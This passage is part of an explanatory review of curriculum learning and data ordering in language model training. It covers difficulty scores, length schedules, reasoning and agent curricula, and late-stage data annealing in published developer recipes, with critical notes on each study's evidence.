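The Flesch score is

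206.8 − 1.015·(words per sentence) − 84.6·(syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. A text with 10 words per sentence and 1.3 syllables per word scores about 87, while one with 25 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about 29.

Simple formulas can give misleading difficulty scores for unusual documents. Elgaar and Amiri's verb variation score divides the number of different verbs by the square root of the total number of verbs. A story with 100 verbs, 40 of them different, scores 4, while a vocabulary list of 400 different verbs scores 20 and would count as much harder. The highest-scoring documents in their data included lists of verbs with translations.

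People and models can also disagree about what is easy. Bengio and colleagues began training with the most common words. Elgaar and Amiri's frequency curriculum instead starts with texts that use rarer words, because in their data texts with more common words tended to have higher loss (correlation 0.73). Computer code partly explains this correlation. It is repetitive and easy for a model to predict, but many of its tokens are missing from word lists compiled from ordinary English, so the scoring software gave them a frequency of zero.

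### A search over scores and schedules

Early results on ordered pretraining were not very encouraging. According to Elgaar and Amiri, Daniel Campos's *Curriculum learning for language modeling* (2021) found that ordering text by linguistic criteria helped less, or not at all, at larger scale. *Beyond Shallow Heuristics* (Toborek, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study that found little or no benefit for models that learn by filling in masked words.

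*Beyond Random Sampling* reports a much larger search, with more than 200 models. Most had half a billion parameters and trained on 10 billion tokens of English web text at a fixed learning rate. The researchers combined six scores (length, Flesch, MTLD, fertility, compression ratio and perplexity) with five schedules:

- **Strict order** sorts a fixed dataset from easy to hard.
- **Linear pacing** divides a larger pool into ten difficulty groups and takes an equal number of tokens from each, easiest first.
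- **Quadratic pacing** takes more tokens from the harder groups. With ten groups, the easiest supplies 1/385 of the tokens and the hardest 100/385.
- **Inverse quadratic pacing** reverses those shares.
- **Interleaving** repeats a short easy-to-hard sequence ten times.

Only strict order uses exactly the same documents as its shuffled baseline. Linear pacing and interleaving keep roughly the same mix of difficulty levels, but the two quadratic schedules change it, so their results reflect both the order of the documents and the changed mix.

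When the text was in strict order of difficulty, the model was ahead of the baseline for about the first 4 billion tokens with every difficulty score except Flesch. The gap then narrowed, and by the end most models were level with the baseline or slightly ahead. The model trained in MTLD order reached a best accuracy 1.8% higher than the baseline's. The model trained in perplexity order did well early but declined later, possibly because the highest-perplexity text was noisy.

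The Flesch order started behind and improved steadily. The paper describes sorting every score in ascending order, which for Flesch would put the hardest text first. Unless the researchers reversed the scale, the Flesch order was an anti-curriculum.

The reported saving is 18–45% of training steps, but the two figures near 45% are for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best accuracy. Accuracy changes slowly near its peak, so this slightly lower target can take far fewer steps to reach. The largest saving for fully matching the baseline was 41.7%, from interleaving by compression ratio. That schedule also beat the baseline throughout training, so a curriculum can work without a single progression from easy to hard.

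The best of the 30 combinations of difficulty score and schedule could have stood out by luck. The researchers ran six strong settings two more times each, and the gains held on average. But those averages include the original runs, which were used to choose the six settings, so luck could still inflate them.

The accuracy measure, an average over eight benchmarks, is also weak for models this small. Two models of the same size and training length, which the researchers used to compare hardware, averaged about 47%. But they scored 18% and 19% on two sets of mostly four-option questions, where guessing would give about 25%, and 49% on a set of two-option questions, where guessing would give 50%.

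### Curricula as a warm-up

The most practical result in *Beyond Random Sampling* comes from training a model first on text ordered by difficulty and then on new text in random order. The baseline used random order throughout.

| Parameters | Tokens (ordered + shuffled) | Score | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10 billion + 10 billion | MTLD, from the best checkpoint | 3.5% |
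| 0.5 billion | 10 billion + 10 billion | MTLD, from the last checkpoint | 2.6% |
| 0.5 billion | 10 billion + 10 billion | Length | 2.2% |
| 0.5 billion | 10 billion + 10 billion | Flesch, quadratic pacing | 1.5% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion + 10 billion | MTLD | 2.1% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion + 10 billion | Flesch, quadratic pacing | 3.2% |
| 3 billion | 20 billion + 20 billion | MTLD | 2.0% |

The second row is the cleanest test of order because both models trained on the same 10 billion tokens and then on the same new 10 billion, and only the order of the first 10 billion differed. The first row shows a larger gain, but it starts from the best checkpoint, which leaves out some of the hardest documents, so the larger gain may come partly from which documents the model saw.

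The researchers also continued a half-billion-parameter run to 100 billion tokens, and the model with the warm-up was still about 3.1 points ahead, a gain in final quality at a fixed budget and not just in early speed. They repeated some runs, but not those with the warm-up, and the baseline levelled off early under the fixed learning rate. As in the translation experiments of Platanios and colleagues, a learning-rate schedule for the baseline might have closed some of the gap.

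### Longer training of smaller models

Elgaar and Amiri trained five models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection that includes code, scientific papers and web pages. They cut the text into samples of 2,048 tokens and compared random order with ascending order by age of acquisition, word frequency and verb variation. They also trained a one-billion-parameter model in random order and by verb variation. Every run used the same samples and training settings.

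They measured how noisy the updates were with the gradient noise scale:

B = (total variance of the gradient across examples) / (squared length of the average gradient)

B is the batch size at which an update has about as much noise as signal. Random order gave a higher B than the curricula in models of 14 to 70 million parameters. In models of up to 160 million parameters, random order also caused a few directions to dominate the output layer late in training, a sign that the layer had run out of capacity. The output layer converts the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Under random order, the loss of these small models fell and then rose again. The curricula largely avoided the change in the output layer.

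The differences had nearly disappeared at 410 million parameters, and Elgaar and Amiri do not treat the billion-parameter runs as evidence of a lasting advantage. This fits the teacher-student theory, in which a curriculum helps only networks that are small for their task.

The orders looked alike after 10 to 60 billion tokens and separated only later, whereas the gains in *Beyond Random Sampling* came early. The two studies trained on very different amounts of text relative to model size. A half-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens has 20 tokens per parameter, while a 14-million-parameter model trained on 300 billion has about 21,000. Elgaar and Amiri's largest effects therefore come from models trained far longer than their size would normally justify.

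Accuracy did not improve on every test. This table shows the difference in final accuracy, in percentage points, between ordering by verb variation and random order on three grammar tests. Elgaar and Amiri picked out these tests, among others, for their large differences, so they are not typical.

| Test | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses with a missing object | +12.2 | +18.7 | +13.6 | +1.2 | −1.5 |
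| Which verbs can take an object | +8.0 | +2.1 | +6.4 | +2.2 | +3.5 |
| Phrases such as "at least" | −30.5 | −15.7 | −4.0 | −17.7 | +1.0 |

Training on texts with few different verbs first helped with some constructions and badly hurt another. To test whether the direction of the ordering mattered, Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb variation order for the 31-million-parameter model. The reversed order gave lower average accuracy on eight benchmarks than the ascending order for most of training, and the late advantage over random order disappeared. The output layer still changed less than under random order, so part of the stabilizing effect did not depend on going from easy to hard.

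### Sorting by difficulty also sorts by source

Elgaar and Amiri's frequency order put much of the GitHub code and Stack Exchange questions early, medical abstracts near the middle and general web pages late. Code has low loss and web pages have high loss, so the subject matter changed along with the difficulty. Under random order, the mix of sources stayed the same throughout.

A model tends to do best on the kind of text it has seen most recently, so if a sorted run ends on web pages and the benchmark uses everyday English, the model may gain from that last stage even if difficulty is irrelevant. Developers use this effect deliberately in data annealing, finishing pretraining on a small, carefully chosen mix. The frequency order lost about 14 points on average on the "at least" test, and Elgaar and Amiri suggest that training on so much code early left the model with too little ordinary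 language at that stage.

One proposed control sorts documents by difficulty within each source while keeping the mix of sources constant. A second control would keep the sequence of sources from the sorted run but shuffle the documents within each source. If that run did as well as the curriculum, difficulty would not be the cause of any gain.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use text from one source. In *On the impact of pretraining data ordering*, Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 65 million parameters on ten million sentences from Italian Wikipedia. One type of model learned to fill in masked words and the other to predict the next word. The researchers sorted the sentences by length, by a readability formula based on sentence and word length, and by a system that combines many linguistic features. They also reversed each order, and ran each of the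 six orders with three random starts. For comparison, they trained 30 models of each type on the sentences in random order.

Final scores on three language tasks differed by only about 0.01 in most cases, and models trained on sorted text often scored slightly below those trained on randomly ordered text. The clearest gain came from showing the next-word model the least readable sentences first. It scored 0.742 on sentiment analysis, against 0.709 to 0.730 with random orders. Each model went through the data three times, so the experiments did not strictly test single-pass training.

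Dini and colleagues also found two ways in which sorting can create a false impression of faster learning:

- Sentences of similar length need less padding, the filler that makes every example in a batch equally long. Sorting by length cut training time for the next-word model from 6 hours 21 minutes to 4 hours 27 minutes. Reversing the order saved just as much, so the saving had nothing to do with starting from easy sentences.
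- Equal numbers of updates can mean very different amounts of text. By the tenth checkpoint, the next-word model had processed 6.5 million tokens in short-to-long order, 27.6 million in random order and 55.9 million in long-to-short order. The last of these seemed to pick up many grammatical features early, but in some cases the lead vanished when the researchers compared models by tokens processed.

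Toborek and colleagues also reduced the influence of source by pairing articles from Simple English Wikipedia, which uses plainer language, with the ordinary English Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. They trained a two-layer model to fill in masked words, with 15 random starts per condition. Training on the simple articles until progress stopped, and then on the ordinary ones, gave a perplexity of 65.3, compared with 69.6 for a random mixture and 70.3 for the reverse order.

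Differences in subject matter cannot easily explain this result, so it is evidence for an easy-to-hard effect. The curriculum improved the final fit but took about 17% more updates. Most of the gain was on simple text, where perplexity fell from 64.2 to 57.8. On ordinary text it fell only from 76.5 to 74.4, which was not a significant change.

Curricula based on length, word rarity and the Flesch score gave no significant gain in the same experiment. All three scores overlapped heavily between the two kinds of article, so they did not capture what the human editors had changed. The model was tiny and the two collections together had only about 7 million tokens, so the result may not hold for models trained on billions of tokens.

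### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, so the limit encourages methods inspired by how children learn, and many teams try curricula.

Curricula have had poor results in the BabyLM Challenges. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports significant gains from one curriculum method in the first challenge, but the most consistent improvements came from other changes, such as new architectures and training objectives. Curricula were the most popular approach in the second challenge. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) estimated that using a curriculum was associated with an average score 3.6 points lower (p = 0.055). New training objectives were associated with an average score 4.5 points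 higher, and newly built datasets with one 4.8 points higher.

This is a correlation among submissions, not an experiment, and the estimate did not adjust for computing power, which was strongly related to scores. Teams that chose curricula may therefore have trained for less time. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that curricula were again the most common approach and that new architectures and training objectives again did best.

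Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, suspected that these curricula failed because they relied on human ideas of difficulty. They first trained a model in random order, then compared the gradient on each document with the average gradient over the whole dataset at each checkpoint. A document's influence is high when the two gradients point in a similar direction, so outliers score low.

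They then trained 84 models, one for each combination of two architectures, three datasets of about 10 million words, and 14 orderings including the random baseline. The largest gains over random order were 12.42 percentage points for RoBERTa, which fills in masked words, and 4.62 points for Llama, which predicts the next word.

The RoBERTa figure can't be attributed to order alone. The rule behind it discarded the least influential half of the documents in each epoch and repeated the rest, so the model trained on different text. More than 90% of the documents the rule kept were child-directed speech, which made up only about half of the original collection. A simple hand-made order, from child-directed speech to books, gained almost as much on the same data (11.77 points).

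RoBERTa's random-order baseline was weak, at 46.6% against 54.1% for Llama. Other orders, including some based on quite different principles, beat random order in 37 of 39 comparisons, so the baseline may have been badly tuned.

The orders that kept every document in each epoch give better evidence. They barely changed the mix of sources over time, so a sequence of domains cannot explain their gains. The best of them raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 51.2% to 59.2% on a dataset with equal numbers of words at each of five stages. But that order ran from low influence to high, as did the order that produced Llama's 4.62-point gain. Low influence correlated weakly with higher difficulty on two conventional scores, so both orders were closer to hard-to-easy than to easy-to-hard.

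Neither easy-to-hard nor hard-to-easy ordering was consistently better across datasets and architectures. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that sorting may help by placing similar documents in the same batch, whether easy or hard documents come first. They trained only one model for each combination, so small differences between orderings may be noise.

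## Experiments that grow sequence or reasoning length

Length is one of the easiest measures of difficulty to compute. Counting the tokens in a text or the steps in a problem requires no reference model, and in some tasks an experimenter can set the length exactly. A schedule that goes from short to long could reduce the compute needed for training, raise accuracy at the lengths in the training data, or help a model succeed at lengths it never trained on, and each of these gains needs separate evidence.

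### Why short sequences cost less

A language model trains on text cut into sequences. A transformer's attention mechanism compares each token with all earlier tokens in its sequence, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. One sequence of 8,192 tokens needs about 33.6 million comparisons. The same tokens cut into 16 sequences of 512 need about 2.1 million, a sixteenth as many.

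The saving on a whole training step is much smaller, because the amount of computation in the rest of the network depends only on the number of tokens. *Dataset Decomposition* (Pouransari, Li and colleagues, 2024) timed a model with a billion parameters, keeping the number of tokens per step fixed. A step took 304 milliseconds with sequences of 8,192 tokens and 243 with sequences of 2,048. Even with sequences of 64 tokens, a step took only about a quarter less time than with 8,192.

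Short sequences can also make early training more stable. In *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma*, Li, Zhang and He (2021) found that large batches and high learning rates shortened GPT-2's training but caused sudden jumps in the loss. The jumps disappeared when every sequence had 128 tokens. When the researchers alternated 900 steps at 128 tokens with 100 steps at 1,024, most jumps came at the switch to long sequences and within the first 5,000 steps. They suspect, but have not shown, that long sequences produce noisier gradients while the weights are still close to random.

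### Warming up the sequence length

Li and colleagues' remedy is a pacing function for length:

L(t) = L_start + (L_end − L_start)·min(t/T, 1)

Here t is the training step and T is the step at which sequences reach full length. If the length grows from 64 to 1,024 tokens and T = 45,000, it is 544 tokens at step 22,500. The table shows results for the model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lower perplexity is better, and the last column gives accuracy at predicting the final word of a passage.

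| Sequences per batch | Length | Tokens | Hours | Perplexity | Final word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Fixed | 157 billion | 341 | 13.89 | 57.3% |
| 512 | Warm-up | 157 billion | 364 | 13.88 | 57.9% |
| 4,096 | Fixed | 157 billion | 151 | 14.76 | 55.1% |
| 4,096 | Warm-up | 157 billion | 155 | 13.72 | 58.5% |
| 4,096 | Warm-up | 121 billion | 121 | 13.88 | 58.2% |

With small batches, the sequence-length warm-up barely changed quality and made training slower, because shorter sequences required more steps. With large batches, it removed the loss jumps and recovered the lost quality. The drop in training time from 341 to 121 hours therefore comes mostly from the larger batch, which the warm-up made usable.

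Processing fewer tokens per step early in training does not explain the gain. In a control, Li and colleagues used full-length sequences but started with fewer per batch, and the loss still jumped. A schedule that stayed at 128 tokens for 20,000 steps and then switched directly to 1,024 diverged at the switch, so the gradual increase also mattered. All the runs used the same random seed.

### The same text in a different order

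The usual way to prepare pretraining text is to join documents end to end and cut the result into equal sequences, so unrelated documents end up in the same sequence. Pouransari and colleagues instead cut each document into pieces whose lengths are powers of two. A document of 1,300 tokens becomes pieces of 1,024, 256, 16 and 4. Each batch contains pieces of one length, and every batch has the same number of tokens.

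This made it possible to test the effect of order directly. The four runs on cut documents in the next table used about 17 billion tokens at each of six sequence lengths, from 256 to 8,192 tokens. The scores are average accuracy in percent on 14 ordinary benchmarks and on questions whose answer is in one of 10, 20 or 30 documents.

| Training | Ordinary benchmarks | Multi-document questions |
|---|---|---|
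| Joined text, always 8,192 tokens | 51.5 | 24.4 |
| Cut documents, random order of lengths | 53.8 | 23.0 |
| Cut documents, short to long | 54.1 | 27.0 |
| Cut documents, short to long, eight times over | 54.9 | 24.1 |
| Cut documents, long to short | 50.3 | 19.6 |

Most of the improvement on ordinary benchmarks came without any curriculum. One pass from short to long text added 0.3 points on those benchmarks, about the typical variation between repeated runs in a related experiment. It added four points on the multi-document questions, where the typical variation was 1.6. The reversed order lowered both scores, but that model finished on the shortest text, so it may have lost some of its skill with long text.

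In the paper's headline result, a model with 410 million parameters reached the baseline's best accuracy more than six times faster than the baseline did. The baseline had almost stopped improving as it neared that accuracy, which inflates the ratio.

Pouransari and colleagues also found that accuracy was close to zero whenever the test was longer than the training sequences. For example, a model trained only on sequences of 1,024 tokens scored 54.0% on the ordinary benchmarks but 0.2% on the multi-document questions, which are about 2,000 to 6,000 tokens long.

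As with other difficulty scores, sorting documents by length can also sort them by source. *SkyLadder* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by leaving the text unchanged and limiting how many earlier tokens each token can attend to. The limit starts at 32 tokens and grows by one token every eight steps until it reaches 8,192, about two thirds of the way through training. The schedule cut training time by 13% with a final limit of 8,192 tokens and by 22% with 32,768.

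A reversed schedule varied the limit over the same number of tokens and then, like the original, trained at the full 8,192 for the last 36 billion tokens. The short-to-long model scored 55.2% on ordinary benchmarks, against 52.6% for the reversed schedule and 52.5% for a constant limit. Because both schedules ended the same way, the last stage of training cannot explain the gap between them. This is some of the best evidence that order matters in pretraining.

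The size of the effect depends on the baseline. When Zhu and colleagues also stopped tokens from attending to neighbouring documents, the constant-limit model improved to 54.3% and the schedule added only 0.5 points. On long text, the schedule usually helped, but it lowered the average score of a billion-parameter model trained on noisier web text from 15.3% to 14.3%.

### Chains of problems

In reasoning tasks, length usually means the number of dependent steps. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems by chaining grade-school ones, so that each answer becomes a number in the next question. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10, the price of a wallet is ten times that, and the $5 the buyer still needs becomes the number of pages in a man's letters. The model gets a reward only if the last answer is correct.

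Chains of problems are harder than accuracy on single problems would predict. Before the experiment's training, the three-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If its errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35.1%. The researchers conclude that long chains also require other skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

They trained the model with a variant of GRPO for 200 steps at each chain length from one to five problems. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training only on single problems, only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of all lengths did not improve accuracy on long chains, even when the mixture was given equal computation. The mixture's failure suggests that order mattered here, whereas in many of the earlier results adding easy examples in any order was enough.

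Sparse rewards are one possible explanation. If every chain of five had the same 3.6% success rate, all 16 attempts in a group would fail about 56% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. After training on chains of up to four, the model solved 9.2% of chains of five without having trained on any. At that rate, only about 21% of groups would fail completely.

The 9.2% figure is also evidence of success at an untrained length, and most of the final gain on chains of five had already appeared by then. But that length is only one step beyond training, and the model still failed more than 90% of the time. Motwani and colleagues also report gains on harder mathematics benchmarks, by a factor of up to 2.06.

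### Longer budgets for agents

For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a search engine, length can mean the maximum number of actions allowed per training attempt. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents that work with images and text, starting with a low limit and raising it as the agent improves. An agent that cannot yet search well mostly uses extra actions to prolong a failing attempt, and each action adds text that the model must process again.

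Such schedules usually rise to a maximum that somebody chose in advance. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, found that success on AppWorld, a test of agents that operate apps, stopped improving beyond a certain limit while the cost kept growing. Their method sets the limit from the agent's own successes:

target = (length that 90% of recent successes do not exceed) + headroom

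new limit = (1 − α)·(old limit) + α·target

If the limit is 50, 90% of successes take at most 18 actions, the headroom is 5 and α is 0.1, then the target is 23 and the limit moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 47.3. Whether the limit started at 10 or 50, it settled in the range where success had levelled off. The method achieved the best success rates with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters and used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step.

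The limit can fall as well as rise, so this is not an easy-to-hard schedule, and the results suggest that matching the budget to the agent matters more than raising it. However, the method counts any attempt that runs past the limit as a failure, so it cannot measure how many actions the agent would have needed. It raises the limit only if more than a tenth of successes finish within the headroom.

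### Sorting problems by whether the model finishes

A limit on answer length wastes computation if many answers hit it. DeepScaleR, an openly released reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained with a limit that rose from 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. Lai and Nissim (2026) point out in *TACLer* that more than 40% of DeepScaleR's answers were cut off in the first stage.

They kept the limit at 8,000 tokens and instead varied which problems the model trained on at each stage. Before training, the model attempts each of about 40,000 mathematics problems once. The first stage uses the 18,110 problems it finishes within the limit, whether right or wrong. The improved model then attempts the whole set again to select problems for the second stage, and the third stage uses all the problems. The model also trains both with and without long thinking, so that users can choose shorter answers.

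Lai and Nissim estimate that this takes less than half the computation of DeepScaleR. Multiplying steps, attempts per problem and token limits gives a reduction of about 56%. That saving comes from the lower token limit and fewer attempts, not from the curriculum, since a control trained on all the problems from the start used the same settings.

On four sets of competition-style problems, the long-thinking mode gained 11.2 points of accuracy over the untrained model with the curriculum and 8.7 in the control without it. The short mode gained 9.3 and 8.4 points. The curriculum made little difference to the length of long-mode answers, which shrank by 42.7% with it and 42.5% without it. It also changed how often the model saw each kind of problem, which may explain part of the accuracy gain.

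### Removing steps from a problem

Another way to control the number of steps is to do some of them for the learner. Liu, Magelinski and colleagues (*Ladders of Thought*, 2026) used a language model to rewrite questions, replacing the facts used in one step with the conclusion they lead to. "Tom buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 6" becomes "Tom has 36 pencils and gives away 6", and then "Tom has 30 pencils". They trained small models on a stronger model's worked solutions to these questions and used a bandit algorithm to pick the difficulty level.

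The results varied by task. A model with 2.7 billion parameters rose from 31.0% to 34.0% on new problems of the kind it was trained on, counting a problem as solved if any of five attempts was correct. It rose from 8.3% to 40.4% on a set of addition and subtraction problems, but fell from 43.6% to 24.0% on one set of questions that require combining facts from several sources.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from the rewritten questions themselves. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 10.2% without rewritten questions, 38.7% with questions simplified by up to one step, 46.1% with up to three steps and 42.6% with all the rewritten questions. The 10.2% figure is probably too low as a baseline, since the same model averaged 28.2% in the main comparison after ordinary training on the original questions.

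The bandit gave the best average test accuracy, followed by easy-to-hard, random and hard-to-easy order. On held-out problems like those used in training, random order did about as well as the bandit. The largest gains were on tests that contain simple word problems, so they do not show that the method helps on longer problems.

### Learning lengths that nobody has labelled

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, tested how far a model can get beyond its labelled data. They trained a transformer with 14 million parameters on correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. Then they repeated these steps:

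1. Generate 50,000 sums that are one digit longer.
2. Use the model's own answers as the labels.
3. Continue training on all the data so far, drawing half the examples from the newest set.

The model became almost perfect at adding numbers of up to 100 digits. By then it had trained on sums of those lengths, but it had never been given the correct answer to a sum longer than 16 digits. In each round it only had to extrapolate to slightly longer sums.

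Small errors can compound in such a process. If each round spoiled 2% of the answers that were still correct, only about 18% would be correct after the 84 rounds from 16 digits to 100. At 0.1% per round, 92% would be correct. Real models tolerate errors better than this calculation implies, because they can learn the general rule while treating some wrong labels as exceptions. When Lee and colleagues inserted errors on purpose, the model tolerated them up to a threshold and then collapsed. It tolerated more after 20 rounds than after five. Errors that resembled the model's own, such as dropped digits, did more harm than random answers.

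Ordinary addition, with the first digit first, collapsed after a few rounds. The researchers then filtered the answers in two ways, neither of which uses the correct answer:

- **Length.** Wrong answers are often too short because the model has skipped digits or steps. The filter discards any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch.
- **Voting.** Several models start from different random seeds, and an answer stays only if enough of them agree. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, single models were right 31% of the time on average, but answers shared by at least four of five models were right 93% of the time.

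With the length filter, a model that started with ten-digit numbers stayed above 98% accuracy on ordinary addition up to 70 digits. With both the length filter and voting, the model progressed from multiplying five-digit numbers to multiplying nine-digit numbers. Without them, it reached only 13.7% accuracy on six-digit numbers after seven rounds. Voting also increased the length of the shortest paths a model could find in a maze from nine moves to 30.

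The filters work partly because the supply of new problems is unlimited. If the five models' errors were independent, only about 3.5% of those multiplication problems would have four correct answers, so a filter this strict could discard most of a fixed dataset. The method also needs a reliable measure of difficulty, and Lee and colleagues note that most real mathematics and language tasks lack one. It cannot start if the model fails on problems just beyond its training, as happened with multiplication when the training examples left out the intermediate steps.

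## What developers report about their training recipes

Most of the experiments so far used small models or short training runs. Developers of large language models work at a scale few academic groups can afford, and many publish technical reports on their training. These reports are good evidence of what developers do but weaker evidence of why it works, because developers usually change several things at once.

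### From fixed mixtures to a late change of data

For several years, developers usually trained on a fixed mixture of sources. According to OpenAI's 2020 report on GPT-3, 60% of the training text came from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, and 3% from Wikipedia. Common Crawl made up more than 80% of the available text, but training used less than half of it and went through Wikipedia more than three times. OpenAI gave more weight to sources it considered better, but the shares stayed the same throughout training, so this was not a curriculum.

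A year earlier, Google's T5 project had trained a model on tasks such as translation mixed with filling in missing text. It sampled each task in proportion to the size of its dataset, up to a cap that kept the largest from crowding out the rest. On most tasks, training on everything at once did worse than pretraining and then training further on the target task.

Developers then began to change the data mixture near the end of pretraining. *Zamba* (2024) credits *MiniCPM* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2024) with the first detailed public account of this practice, and adds that others may already have been using it without disclosing it.

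### How annealing works

Data annealing usually has these steps:

1. Pretrain on a broad mixture, mostly web pages, at a high learning rate.
2. Near the end, replace part of the mixture with a smaller set of selected text, such as textbooks, mathematics, code, and questions with answers.
3. Lower the learning rate towards zero while training on the new mixture.

Many developers call this stage mid-training, a term that also covers training on longer sequences.

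Hu and colleagues used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training and then falls. During the decay, it halved every 5,000 updates, or about every 20 billion tokens. In tests on a small model, a decay over the last 10% of the tokens gave the best results, and 2.5% was too short. The shape of the decay seems to matter less, since *Maximize Your Data's Potential* (2024) found a negligible difference between linear and cosine decay.

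Lowering the learning rate reduces the loss even if the data stay the same. Hu and colleagues found that the weights changed most before the learning rate decayed, while the loss barely moved. Once the steps became small, the loss dropped quickly and successive gradients began to point in similar directions. Large steps probably keep overshooting a good point, while small ones let the parameters settle into it.

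### Recipes from 2024 to 2026

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, in three stages. After the main stage, Meta raised the sequence length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six steps, using about 800 billion tokens. It then lowered the learning rate to zero over the final 40 million tokens while increasing the share of data from its best sources. The 40 million figure may be a misprint, because it would amount to only two or three updates at 16 million tokens each.

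The Allen Institute for AI gives much more detail about its open models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025). Three reports from 2026 describe larger late stages: *Index SLM Technical Report*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, from the video company Bilibili; *Loop the Loopies!*; and *K2-Horizon*, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

| Model | Main stage (tokens) | Late stage (tokens) | Late share | What enters late |
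|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2.4B | about 1 trillion | about 0.1 trillion | 9% | Instructions with answers, school textbooks, coding problems |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 50 billion | 1% | Filtered web pages, mathematics, instructions, reference works |
| Olmo 3 | about 6 trillion | 100 billion | 2% | Mathematics, code, question-answer pairs, worked reasoning |
| Index-1.9B | 2.4 trillion | 400 billion | 14% | Books, papers, encyclopedias, instructions |
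| Loopie | 2.3 trillion | 1.26 trillion | 36% | Instructions, synthetic reasoning, code, mathematics |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 11% | Long documents, reasoning, code, records of agents at work |

The K2-Horizon team kept the learning rate at its peak until the end of pretraining and then averaged the last few checkpoints, which has an effect similar to decaying the learning rate. During the first 1.1 trillion tokens of mid-training, the team returned the learning rate to its peak and then lowered it to a tenth of that value. They kept it there while increasing the sequence length from 32,000 to 128,000 and then 512,000 tokens.

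### Separating the learning rate from the data

The OLMo 2 developers ran the control that most reports lack. From the same seven-billion-parameter checkpoint, they trained on 50 billion tokens of each of several data mixtures, including the original pretraining mixture, while lowering the learning rate to zero. The table gives each run's scores. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and the last column covers 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

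| Data during the decay | Multiple-choice tests | Tests with written answers | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the decay) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Original mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web pages and reference works | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| The same kinds of text, with mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| The same kinds of text, with mathematics and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

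The decay alone accounts for 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained on the multiple-choice tests and 2.0 of the 3.3 points gained on MMLU. In mathematics, the whole gain came from the new data. Comparing scores before and after annealing therefore overstates the data's effect, because ordinary text would also have brought some of the improvement. *MiniLingua* (2025) attributes a sharp drop in loss during the decay to its high-quality data, but the same drop occurs without a change of data.

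The size of the jump also depends on how the model was trained before it. The OLMo 2 developers found that a higher learning rate made pretraining worse but made the later decay more effective, so the final training loss was almost the same.

Li and colleagues tested two learning-rate schedules, each with and without a larger share of curated text in the last tenth of training. Under the warmup-stable-decay schedule, the larger share gave the best average score of the four runs. Under a cosine schedule, which reduces the rate gradually from early on, it slightly lowered the score. They suspect that the cosine schedule left too little learning rate for the model to adapt. In their comparison of schedules, the rate fell to a tenth of its peak, so a cosine curve would already be down to about 12% of the peak when the last tenth of training began.

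*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) has a similar result. Its experiments mixed a small target dataset into the end of training. The paper reports that mathematics data was about 28 times as efficient when the learning rate decayed over only the last 10% of that stage as when it decayed throughout.

### Does late data work because it comes late?

Hu and colleagues argued that good data help more when concentrated at the end of pretraining than when spread throughout it, but they did not train a model on the evenly spread version. They compared models trained on ordinary text during the decay phase with models trained on the special mixture during that phase, and gave both the same fine-tuning afterwards. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, the special mixture raised MMLU from 44.6 to 50.9 and GSM8K from 27.7 to 42.3. For the smaller model, MMLU rose from 47.9 to 49.6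 but GSM8K fell from 34.2 to 31.8. Doubling the amount of fine-tuning instead made almost no difference, so exposure before fine-tuning seems to matter. However, the models trained on ordinary text saw far less of the special data, so the results could still reflect the overall mix of data rather than its order.

There are good reasons to expect later data to count for more. Many optimizers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. In the K2-Horizon model with 32 billion parameters, the shrinkage is the learning rate times the weight-decay setting:

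(1.5 × 10⁻⁴) × 0.06 = 9 × 10⁻⁶ per update

In a run of 1.1 million updates, the direct contribution of an update made halfway through shrinks to less than 1% of its original size, while an update made in the last tenth keeps at least 37% of its contribution. Later text reinforces many of the same patterns, so the model does not lose 99% of what it learned early, but anything that appears only in the early text is at a disadvantage.

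The staged and mixed runs in *DeepSeekMath* come closest to a direct test because they used identical data. Training on mathematics last helped mathematics but hurt programming, which fits a recency effect and shows that relying on one can weaken skills trained earlier.

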